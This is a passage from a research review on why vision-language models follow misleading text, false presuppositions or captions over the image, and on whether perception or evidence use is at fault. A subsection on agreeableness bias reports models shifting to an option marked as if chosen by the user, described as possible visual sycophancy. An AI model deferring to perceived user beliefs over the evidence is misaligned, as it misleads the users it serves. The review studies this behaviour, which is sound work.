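This defence fails when the picture itself settles the question. Someone who asks what kind of fracture an X-ray shows wants to know what is in the X-ray, so their assumption that there is a fracture also needs checking. A cooperative person would say that there is no fracture, or that there are three waterlilies rather than four, and then help with the rest. The defence is even weaker when the model has already said, when asked directly, that the object is absent, or when it invents details to support the false claim, such as the rows and columns of wine glasses that Qwen2-VL described. In Pi and colleagues'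 test, the user even admitted to being unsure, which invites disagreement.

How sceptical a model should be depends on how often users are wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. The CP-Bench scores allow a rough estimate. HalluVL-DPO made LLaVA-1.5-7B 27.6 points worse on true presuppositions and 73.0 points better on false ones. If both mistakes cost the same, the two versions do equally well when the share of false presuppositions is

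27.6 / (27.6 + 73.0) ≈ 27%

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figure is about 25%. If false presuppositions are rarer than that, as they probably are in everyday use, the original models give more correct answers. But the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. A needless objection may make the user send one more message, while an invented fracture could lead to the wrong treatment. If accepting a false presupposition does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the more sceptical LLaVA is the better choice once about 4% of questions contain a false presupposition.

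## Whether models fail to see the image or fail to use it

Suppose a model describes four waterlilies in an image that shows three. If its image tokens don't distinguish three flowers from four, the remedy is a better encoder, because no change to the language model could recover the right count. The copying and training explanations assume instead that the count reaches the language model but the prompt overrides it. If so, researchers should find the correct count inside the model even when its answer is wrong.

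Two results above favour the view that models fail to use the image. Ablating a few attention heads made three models give the true count far more often, and HalluVL-DPO taught Qwen2-VL to reject false presuppositions without changing its image encoder. Neither change could have worked if the image tokens had lacked the evidence. But Rudman and colleagues tested each model only on pictures it had already counted correctly, which excludes the pictures where weak perception is most likely.

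### The case for weak perception

The best-known version of this case is *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They looked for pairs of visibly different images with almost the same CLIP embedding. Each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. They then wrote 300 simple questions, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", about 150 of these pairs.

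A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP on its own by having it match pictures with short descriptions. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 matched only 3 of 15 pairs that differed in quantity. Larger versions of CLIP did better on only two of the nine kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object. Across the nine kinds, CLIP's scores correlated at more than 0.7 with both LLaVA-1.5's and InstructBLIP's. This suggests that the models inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but each correlation rests on only nine points, and some kinds of difference may be harder for any system.

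Later work weakened this argument. These tests of CLIP use one embedding for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) found that vision-language models can extract fine detail from the same encoder where CLIP fails to, partly because they use these patch vectors. Two pictures that CLIP can't tell apart may therefore still give the language model different patch vectors.

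Weak perception could also explain why the prompt's wording matters. In the earlier chair calculation, the image evidence was 20 to 1 against there being a chair. Suppose three quarters of the questions that presuppose a chair come with a picture of one, so that the wording alone makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour. Combined with the image evidence, the odds of a chair are 3 × 1/20, and the model should object. If a chair would look so small or blurred that the image evidence is only 2 to 1 against it, the odds are 3 × 1/2, or 1.5 to 1 in favour, and going along with the question is the better guess. This fits the finding that models copy the prompt's number more when they are less sure of their own count.

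### Small details

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) gives the best causal evidence that models miss fine detail. The study sorted TextVQA questions about text in images by how much of the image the text covered. "Small" text covers less than 0.5% of the image, or fewer than three of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, and "large" text covers at least 5%.

They then gave each model the original picture along with an enlarged crop of the area containing the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

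| Model | Small, no crop | Small, with crop | Large, no crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

All five models did worse on small writing, and the crop helped far more with small writing than with large. The question stayed the same, so a language prior alone can't explain the original errors. The models could not read the word when they had too few pixels of it.

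The crop also shows the model where to look, which could account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring attention in the four open models. They attended more to the area with the answer than to other areas of the same size, by about as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. Attention is weak evidence of what a model uses, but this result suggests that finding the writing was not the main problem.

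Part of the loss happens before the encoder, when the system shrinks the picture to the size the encoder accepts. Newer models that accept more pixels should lose less at this step, and GPT-4o already lost much less than BLIP-2.

More recent tests show that perception can still be the limit. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (October 2026) studies writing that people can read by squinting. Fine-tuning only the language model gave a score of 27.3 on its benchmark, while fine-tuning the encoder as well gave 72.5. If the encoder had already passed on the letters in an easily usable form, training the language model alone should have raised the score more. *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which training without the vision module soon stopped helping on its perception tasks but worked just as well on three ordinary benchmarks.

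Low scores alone don't show whether a model fails to see the image or fails to use it. On *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual skills that children develop before language, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and people scored 94.1%. The paper lists loss of fine detail among the causes, but it attributes all of them to the model turning what it sees into words. If so, the fault is at least partly in how the model uses the image.

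### Redrawing the image from the model's own tokens

A model can answer wrongly because it failed to see the image or because it failed to use what it saw, so researchers need to find out what the image tokens contain without relying on the answer. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) did this by turning the tokens back into pictures.

They used three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and left their weights unchanged. They passed the image tokens from the last layer of the language model through a trainable connector to an image generator. The connector and generator learned to redraw the original picture from these tokens alone.

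The training pictures were ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so none showed an animal with an altered number of legs. A generator with too little information about the image should therefore draw the usual number, as in its training pictures. An extra leg in the redrawn picture must come from the image tokens.

Li and colleagues then used the altered animals from Vo and colleagues' study, on which all three models scored close to zero. Two people counted the legs in each redrawn picture. The altered count was preserved in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for each of the other two models. In smaller tests of altered colours, sizes and weights, people could identify the altered answer in 92–98% of the redrawn pictures. The redrawn pictures lost most of the fine texture.

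For these animals, the result rules out the simplest form of the weak-perception account, which is that information about the extra leg never reaches the language model. Image tokens can't take in information from the question that follows them, so whatever they contain after the last layer must already have been there when they entered the language model.

But the original image file would pass this test perfectly, even though it contains no representation of the number five. Redrawing a dog with five legs requires information about where each leg is, while answering "five" also requires separating the legs and counting them. Passing the test therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the language model can easily turn it into a number.

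A third possibility, between not seeing the image and not using it, is that the model has the details but never works out the answer from them. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites research that places the difficulty with counting at the step where a model maps what it has represented to a number word. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found a related problem with shapes: models did much better on those with names than on those without, even though classifiers trained on the models' internal features found enough information for both. According to the paper, a model can match a named shape by its learned label instead of comparing the pixels.

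### Following the image and ignoring it

Li and colleagues also built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 altered images, to test whether a model can choose between the image and what it already knows. One image shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The question is what surrounds the tower, and the model gets it with two different instructions:

- "Consider only the image to answer the question." The right answer is the desert.
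- "Ignore the image to answer the question." The right answer is the city.

For each instruction, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. A model scores on an image only if it prefers the right answer both times:

paired score = images with both preferences right / all images

A model scores zero if it always follows the image or always gives the usual answer. Six models with up to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, averaged 14.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

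To test how much of this is specific to images, Li and colleagues replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same altered fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by the iceberg." The instructions told the models either to consider the statement or to ignore it. The models averaged 43.4%.

The difference comes almost entirely from the instruction to follow the evidence, which the models obeyed 73.9% of the time when the evidence was a sentence and 45.7% when it was an image. When told to ignore the evidence, they succeeded about equally often, 69.5% of the time for a sentence and 68.9% for an image.

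Combining these figures with the paired scores shows how the models responded to each image or sentence. For images, the models were right in 45.7% of cases under the first instruction and in 14.7% under both, so in 31.0% of cases they gave the image's answer under both instructions. The same subtraction gives the other rows, in percent.

| Behaviour under the two instructions | Image | Sentence |
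|---|---|---|
| Follows both instructions | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Gives the altered answer both times | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Gives the usual answer both times | 54.2 | 26.1 |
| Does the opposite of both instructions | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The instruction changed the models' preferred answer for only about 15% of the images. The models got stuck on the altered answer equally often with images and sentences, but got stuck on the usual answer twice as often with images as with sentences.

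Li and colleagues argue that weak perception can't explain why a model follows an image after being told to ignore it. A model that answers that a watermelon is red because the picture shows a red one has clearly detected the colour. That is true of the watermelon, but when models give the usual answer despite the image, the question tends to be about a different attribute. Before fine-tuning, the models leaned towards the image for colour and size, and towards the usual answer for count, weight, and the questions about surroundings and similar features. Good perception of colour therefore doesn't show that the models had a usable count.

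The scores for separate attributes show how much the type of evidence matters. These are average paired scores before any fine-tuning.

| Attribute | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Surroundings and similar features | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Count | 2.8 | 60.4 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 29.2 |

For count, the models scored best with sentences and near zero with images. A model can read the number in a sentence but has to count the objects in an image. Li and colleagues conclude in an appendix that tasks differ in how well the model can access the visual evidence, not in whether it then follows that evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion that seeing is rarely the problem. The two conclusions are consistent only if "seeing" means that the image tokens contain the details, not that the model has extracted the answer from them.

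The advantage of sentences over images was larger in the bigger model of each family. It grew from 9.1 to 20.6 points between Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, from 18.0 to 55.8 points between Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, and from 26.8 to 41.5 points between Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. This doesn't mean that larger models see less, because the advantage also grows if a larger model handles sentences better while its score with images stays the same. The advantage is a text-image performance gap, and the study didn't measure the modality gap.

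### Steering a model towards the image

If the evidence is present but unused, changing how the language model chooses should improve its answers. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways.

Fine-tuning each model on 1,136 examples, all about surroundings and similar features, raised the average paired score from 14.7% to 52.7%. Much of the gain carried over to colour, which the training examples didn't cover. Count and weight improved least.

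The other method was a steering vector. An earlier paper, *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), had made such vectors by subtracting a model's activations under one prompt from those under another. Li and colleagues instead learned a vector in three steps:

1. They ran a fine-tuned model with each instruction and copied attention outputs from one run into the other. A fairly narrow band of layers, in the middle to upper part of each model, was enough to switch the answer.
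2. In the last of these layers, they learned a direction u, of length one, that carried the choice between the image and prior knowledge.
3. They went back to the original model, removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's position along u to a fixed value.

If h is the model's internal vector at the last position in the prompt, the new vector is:

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The first two terms remove the component of h along u, and the last term replaces it with the chosen value c. The rest of h stays the same. One value of c steers the model towards the image and another towards the usual answer.

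The average paired score was 37.7% with this vector and no instruction, compared with 14.7% for the original models with instructions. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the gain depends on the particular direction.

The steering vector is good evidence that models fail to use the image. The same value of c applies to every picture, so it can't supply the fact that a particular tower stands in a desert. When steering makes a model switch to the answer the image supports, the model must already have had that information.

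The paired score overstates how much the models improved at using images, because much of the gain came from ignoring the image more reliably when they were supposed to. When the models were supposed to follow the image, steering raised the share of cases in which they did from 45.7% to 54.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 62.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so even after fine-tuning they often preferred the usual answer to the one in the image. Poor extraction of the answer could explain many of the remaining failures, especially for count and weight.

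The study is also limited to coarse attributes, which encoders capture more reliably than small objects or textures, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Its sentences state the altered answer outright, so they give an upper bound on how well a model could follow the evidence rather than a fair comparison. Unlike the waterlily prompt, its questions don't contain a false description of the picture.

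### Encoders that do better than their models

A different approach is to test the encoder directly and compare its score with the whole model's. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this with four encoders, each connected to the Vicuna-1.5 language model. The encoders stayed frozen during training, so each had the same weights on its own as inside the vision-language model.

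In one task, a dot marks a point on an object, such as an animal's left leg, and the model has to choose the matching point from four dots in another picture. To test the encoder, Fu and colleagues compared its vector for the patch under the first dot with its vectors for the patches under the other four, and chose the most similar. This required no training. Only the depth test, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, needed a trained readout.

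The table shows the results for CLIP, in percent. The last column shows how often the whole model was right when given a blank image.

| Task | CLIP alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching points across views or lighting | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Judging which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
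| Matching art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

CLIP alone did better on every task. The picture raised the whole model's accuracy by more than about two points only on art styles, and on two tasks the model scored lower with the picture than with a blank image. Fu and colleagues found the same drop from encoder to model with the other three encoders, and in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the language model.

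They then looked for where the information was lost. The same readouts generally still worked on image tokens after the projector and through most of the language model's layers. Adding vectors trained on 1,000 examples to the prompt helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

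The experiment gives the encoder an advantage because the researchers chose which patches to compare and how, while the whole model had to find the labelled dots, work out the task from the question and report a letter. The whole model could therefore score low because it failed to compare the patches, even if it used the right ones. The experiment still rules out the encoder as the main cause of failure on tasks where the encoder alone scores high.

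However, CLIP's scores of 38.4% and 29.5% are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so even a perfect language model using the same comparison would do badly on those tasks. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that current encoders have shortcomings. Their finding that the language model was the best part to train also contrasts with the result for squint text, where training the language model alone was not enough. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the part that limits performance may well depend on the task.

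*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) supports the same conclusion for another visual skill, judging how steeply a textured surface slants. Its classifiers could recover slant from the vision modules of four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B. The paper locates the failure where the visual information meets the language model.

### Inside the model when the answer is wrong

If weak perception caused the errors, the visual evidence inside a model should be weaker when it answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), using 493 pictures of objects with altered colours, such as a blue banana. They tested ten models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters, so their evidence extends to larger models than most studies do.

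One test measured, for each picture, how much the model's internal state changed when the banana was blue instead of yellow. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the average distance between the two states was 31.0 when the model favoured "blue", the correct answer, and 30.5 when it favoured "yellow". The difference was equally small in most of the other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the distance was 32.0 for right answers and 26.8 for wrong ones, so weaker perception may partly explain that model's errors.

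A large distance shows that the model detected a change, but not that it identified the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to read the colour from early layers. The classifiers were almost equally accurate whether the model answered correctly or not, so most colour errors arose after the model had represented the colour.

In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) looked for similar evidence in captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described 500 MSCOCO photographs and named an absent object at 190 points across 176 captions. At 63.2% of these points, an object that was in the picture appeared among the model's 50 most probable words, and at 95.8% one appeared among the top 500, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries.

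This is weaker evidence that the model identified the right answer than it seems, because a caption that has reached the point of naming an object makes many common object words likely. The proportion of absent objects in the top 500 would be a useful comparison. A model could also detect a table without detecting that there is no chair.

Cho and Kim ran a better test, in which they removed the image tokens. They kept each caption's wording the same and, at every step, compared how strongly the model favoured the most likely real object and the most likely hallucinated one.

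| Steps compared | With image tokens | Without image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All words in all captions | Real objects higher | Hallucinated objects higher |
| All words in captions with a hallucination | Real objects higher | Hallucinated objects higher |
| Only the hallucinated words | Hallucinated objects higher | Hallucinated objects higher |

The first two rows show that the image tokens generally steer the model towards what is in the picture, even in captions that contain an error. In the last row, the result with image tokens follows from how the researchers chose the steps, since the model had picked an absent object as its most probable word. The result without image tokens is more informative because the preceding words alone already favoured an absent object, which fits the idea that a language prior produced the error.

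But removing the image tokens also changed the balance between real and hallucinated objects much less at these steps than elsewhere. The image was therefore giving the model little help when it made the error. The comparison doesn't show whether the language model failed to use the relevant image tokens or whether those tokens contained little information about the object.

Changing the question can show that a model has more visual evidence than its answer suggests. A 2026 forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes a model that tended to give the same verdict whether it was asked about a present or an absent object. The model was then asked to choose between the two, as in "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" On the same 39 pictures and word pairs, it was right 38 times with the options in one order and 37 times with the order reversed.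 Choosing between two objects is easier than judging one, because the model only needs to tell which has more support, but without the visual evidence it would have been right only about half the time.

### How to separate the two accounts for fine detail

There is good evidence that models often fail to use colour and other coarse features even when that information reaches the language model. For small objects, fine texture and difficult counts, poor perception remains a plausible explanation. Telling the two explanations apart in those cases requires a test that adds no new visual information.

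Highlighting part of an image can test whether a model fails to use information it already has, whereas an enlarged crop supplies pixels that the model didn't have before. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked image tokens to focus models on the regions with the relevant evidence, and accuracy rose in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. If highlighting corrects an answer about a small detail, the detail was already in the image tokens, but if only a crop corrects it, the tokens probably lacked it.

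A further control would crop the detail from the shrunken picture that the encoder received, then enlarge the crop. The model would get more image tokens for the detail but no new visual information. Any improvement would then come from how the encoder and language model process the detail, and any extra improvement from a crop of the full-resolution image would come from the pixels lost in shrinking.

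Researchers could also apply the redrawing test to small details, or train classifiers to read them from the image tokens. Success would show that the information is there, but failure would not prove that it is missing, because a classifier may miss information that another method could recover. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives this warning about its own tests of 14 encoders. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) found that, for charts, the encoder's output contained much more information than simple readouts could extract, although the encoder was still a critical bottleneck.

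The most relevant experiment for the waterlily error would combine these methods with a false phrase. Researchers would first test which small details they can recover from the image tokens, then ask two questions about each detail, one neutral and one that presupposes something false. If weak perception explains why the wording overrides the image, models should accept the false phrase mainly when the detail can't be recovered. If the fault lies in how models use the image, they should often accept the phrase even when the detail can be recovered and they answer the neutral question correctly.

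## Whether text always outweighs the image

People often shorten the copying and training explanations to "text wins", meaning that a model follows the words whenever they contradict the picture. Deng and colleagues found that most models followed false descriptions, which seems to support this. But all their questions were about the image, so following the image was always right, and the test couldn't show whether a model would also follow the image when it shouldn't.

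### A picture and a caption that disagree

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (July 2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested both whether text overrides the image and whether the image overrides text. They paired each picture with a caption naming something else, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They then asked either "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" and offered five options, including both the dog and the cat.

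Of the four 7-billion-parameter models tested, almost all did worse when they were given a conflicting source than when they had only the source they were asked about. Most wrong answers named what the conflicting source showed.

Models differed in whether they wrongly favored the image or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption. Their answers described the picture, although the right answer was a word in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the five datasets.

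Qwen2.5-VL's behaviour depended on the pictures. When asked what was in the image, it was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10 it mostly gave the answer in the caption.

### Three hypotheses about the errors

One possible cause is that the model loses information about one of the sources. To test this, Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the object in the picture and the object named in the caption from the model's activations. After the early layers, both classifiers were highly accurate, whichever source the question was about.

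The models also encoded the conflict between image and text, as well as the content of each. Another classifier learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and its accuracy on Pascal VOC approached 100% in the last layers. It also worked on objects absent from its training data, though slightly less well in those layers. These results don't show that the models used the information about the conflict.

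The remaining hypothesis was that one source dominates the model's internal representation. Hua and colleagues sorted the internal vectors into as many clusters as there were kinds of object. If all the pictures of dogs end up in one cluster whatever their captions say, the image dominates. If everything captioned "cat" ends up together, the caption does. They scored the match between clusters and labels with V-Measure, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 when the clusters reveal nothing about the labels. They then calculated:

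salience gap = V-Measure for the requested source − V-Measure for the other source

The table shows this gap for Qwen2.5-VL, along with its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Image question: accuracy | Image question: gap | Caption question: accuracy | Caption question: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 0.57 | 86.0 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 0.52 | 86.6 | 0.41 |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4 | 0.10 | 78.1 | 0.47 |
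| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | −0.19 | 98.3 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | −0.28 | 98.4 | 0.81 |

On Pascal VOC, the clusters followed the image when the question was about the image, and the caption when the question was about the caption. On the CIFAR datasets, they followed the caption in both cases. Across all models, datasets and questions, the correlation between the gap and accuracy was 0.94.

This correlation is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because the vectors came from the last layer, just before the model outputs its answer. Vectors that lead to the answer "cat" may cluster together only because the model has already computed that answer. Changing the representation and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test of cause.

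### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-VL by multiplying the output of one attention head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10. They used 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC and asked both questions about each. Two kinds of head stood out:

- A router head promotes whichever source the question names. Strengthening it helps with both questions, and weakening it makes the model answer from either source more or less at random.
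- A promotion head favours one source whatever the question. Strengthening a caption promotion head produces more answers from the caption even when the question is about the image.

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, in percent, after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

| Strengthened head | Pascal VOC: image | Pascal VOC: caption | CIFAR-10: image | CIFAR-10: caption | CUB-Color: image | CUB-Color: caption |
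|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| Router | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 | 60.8 | 73.2 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 | 63.1 | 43.5 |
| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 | 40.3 | 95.6 |

The promotion heads worked as described on every dataset, including those not used to choose them. The router head was less consistent, since it made the model worse at reporting the captions of the bird pictures. The salience gap usually moved in the same direction as accuracy, which suggests that these heads influence which source dominates.

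Even with the most helpful head, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about more than half the CIFAR-10 pictures, so a single badly set head doesn't explain the failure. The tiny pictures may have provided weaker evidence than a caption that names the object.

Qwen2.5-VL has some heads that push towards the image and others that push towards the text. The caption promotion head resembles the copying heads that Rudman and colleagues found in related models, but it is in the middle layers, whereas the strongest of those were in the first layers.

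### "In the image" as a selector

The two questions in this experiment call for the same kind of answer but name different sources. The phrase "in the image" is therefore meant to select which of two available answers the model gives. On CIFAR-10 the phrase usually failed, much as "Ignore the image" often failed in Li and colleagues' tests.

*Instruction Anchor* (February 2026) describes how the selection may work. It finds that early layers pass information from both the image and the text to the instruction's tokens without favouring either. Later layers then strengthen the source that the instruction names, mostly through a small set of attention heads. Blocking 5% of the identified heads made models much worse at following the named source but preserved their general abilities. Strengthening selected heads corrected up to about 60% of the failures.

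The selector's task is harder in the waterlily prompt because the phrase that directs the model to the image, "the four waterlilies in the image", also contains the false number. Hua and colleagues labeled their false text "Caption:", so the model could set it aside as a separate source. To set aside "four", the model would have to treat part of the user's request as a claim to check. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether strengthening a router head would help with that.

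### The same passage as text and as a picture

A photograph differs from a caption in more than form, because a model has to interpret the photograph to identify the object that the caption names. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, September 2026) removed most of this difference by giving models the same passage either as text or as a picture of that text.

They first asked each of 13 models factual questions five times without any evidence and kept only those it answered consistently. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the model's answer and measured how often the model followed it:

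image-over-text score = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

I is the rate at which the model followed the passage when it was shown as an image, and T is the rate when it was given as text. In a further test, the model received two passages at once, one as an image and one as text, each supporting a different false answer. The table shows some of the scores on ConflictQA, one of the two datasets. A positive score means the model favoured the image.

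| Model | One passage | Image first, then text | Text first, then image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1 | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

When given one passage, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text, though six of those had scores below 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed by far the largest difference. The reported figures imply that it followed the passage about 53% of the time when the passage was an image and 21% when it was text. The LLaVA models preferred text in every test.

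With two passages, the order often decided which one a model favoured. On ConflictQA, the preferred form changed with the order in eight of the 13 models. Seven of those favoured whichever passage came last, and GPT-4o favoured the first. On the other dataset, NQ-Swap, Lee and colleagues count six changes, but they report opposite signs for one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results, so the number could be seven. Most open models receive the image before the prompt, so the text would have an advantage in the waterlily case if the preference for whatever comes last applies there too.

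Misreading doesn't seem to explain these results, because three of the open models transcribed the pictured passages almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues didn't report transcription accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the largest preference for images.

Instructions also failed to correct the imbalance reliably. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to consider the text and the image jointly, its score with the image first rose from an almost balanced 1.8 to 71.3. The same instruction made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more balanced. Telling models to focus on one form gave similarly unstable results.

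The way a system prepares the image can matter too. When Qwen2.5-VL received images cut up the way LLaVA's software does it, its score on single NQ-Swap passages fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own −34.9. Some of the drop could be because the recut passages were harder to read. Resizing images by Qwen's method barely changed LLaVA's score.

### Marks that draw attention

Changing a picture's appearance can also change a model's answer when the words stay the same. Lee and colleagues found that printing the whole passage in red or on a yellow background made little difference, but applying the same colours only to the words that contained the answer shifted the models' preferences much more. Because this kind of highlighting requires knowing the answer in advance, the result shows how strong the effect of emphasis can be without establishing its usual strength.

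In August 2024, Lim and Lee had already found something similar in models that are now old. For *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, they showed models pictures of multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with one option marked, for example by a filled-in bubble and coloured text. The models shifted towards the marked option even when it contradicted their earlier answer.

The size of the shift varied greatly between models and types of question. On general knowledge questions, marking an option made Gemini 1.5 Flash choose it 30 to 45 percentage points more often, while LLaVA-1.5-7B showed no significant change. Claude Haiku's choices shifted by at most 20 points on those questions, but in one layout they shifted by up to 65 points on questions about social situations.

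A filled-in bubble can look like the user's own answer, so this may be a visual form of sycophancy. If so, the model is responding to cues about the user's beliefs, which can come from the image as well as the prompt.

### When the picture contradicts common knowledge

Language priors don't always overrule the image, and a strange picture can often change a familiar answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the", along with pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. They kept only sentences that the models completed in the usual way without the picture. With the picture, the models favored the usual completion in only 27% and 24% of cases, respectively.

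The image can override general knowledge even when the question asks for general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters a blue strawberry and asked, "What color is a strawberry usually?" With pictures in normal colours, the models answered such questions correctly 92% to 96% of the time. With altered colours, that fell to between 18% and 56%, because the models gave the colour in the picture even though the word "usually" indicated that the question was about the typical colour.

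Lietzow and colleagues then switched off between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads in cases where the model had correctly answered both a question about the usual colour and one about the picture. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but it changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

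That default may not extend beyond details that are easy to see. Lietzow and colleagues also found the same pattern with other kinds of strange scene, though they had only 17 to 33 examples per model. Vo and colleagues found the reverse for counting: models shown a chicken with three legs usually answered that it had two. Models therefore don't consistently favour either the image or what they have learned to expect. One possible reason for the difference is that a strawberry's colour covers much of the picture, while a count has to be worked out from several parts of it.

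### How strong each source is

These results make more sense if models combine evidence from the text and the image instead of always following one. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying how hard each was to use. The text might say that a square is blue, or that it is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. The image might show one clear square, or a small, partly hidden one among many other shapes.

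One study measured a model's uncertainty about the text and the image separately, based on how widely it spread its probability over possible answers. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the image. When they were equally uncertain about both, the Qwen models leaned towards the image, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

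*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) also found that the preference for text or image depends on the task. Models favoured text for simple questions and shifted towards images as the questions became more complex. The balance ranged from 56.8 points in favour of the image to 74.4 points in favour of text, depending on the task and the model.

In October 2026, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this idea into a formula. It resembles the odds calculations for the chair in the earlier sections, but gives each source its own weight:

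preference for the text's answer = prior + a × (text evidence) + b × (image evidence)

All the quantities except a and b are log odds. Positive values favour the text's answer, so the image evidence is normally negative. Barua and colleagues measured these quantities by giving the model the question alone, then with only the text, then with only the image. The weights a and b represent any bias towards one source.

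A model can follow the text without being biased towards it. Suppose a passage supports "four" with a strength of 3, a picture supports "three" with a strength of 2, and the model has no prior preference. If the model gives both a weight of 1, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so it answers "four". If it gives the text a weight of only 0.6, the total is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which narrowly favours "three".

They tested the formula on four open models while blurring the images and randomly replacing words in the passages. They set the formula's weights using cases with at most one damaged source. When both sources were damaged, it explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3 4B. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did considerably worse for all four.

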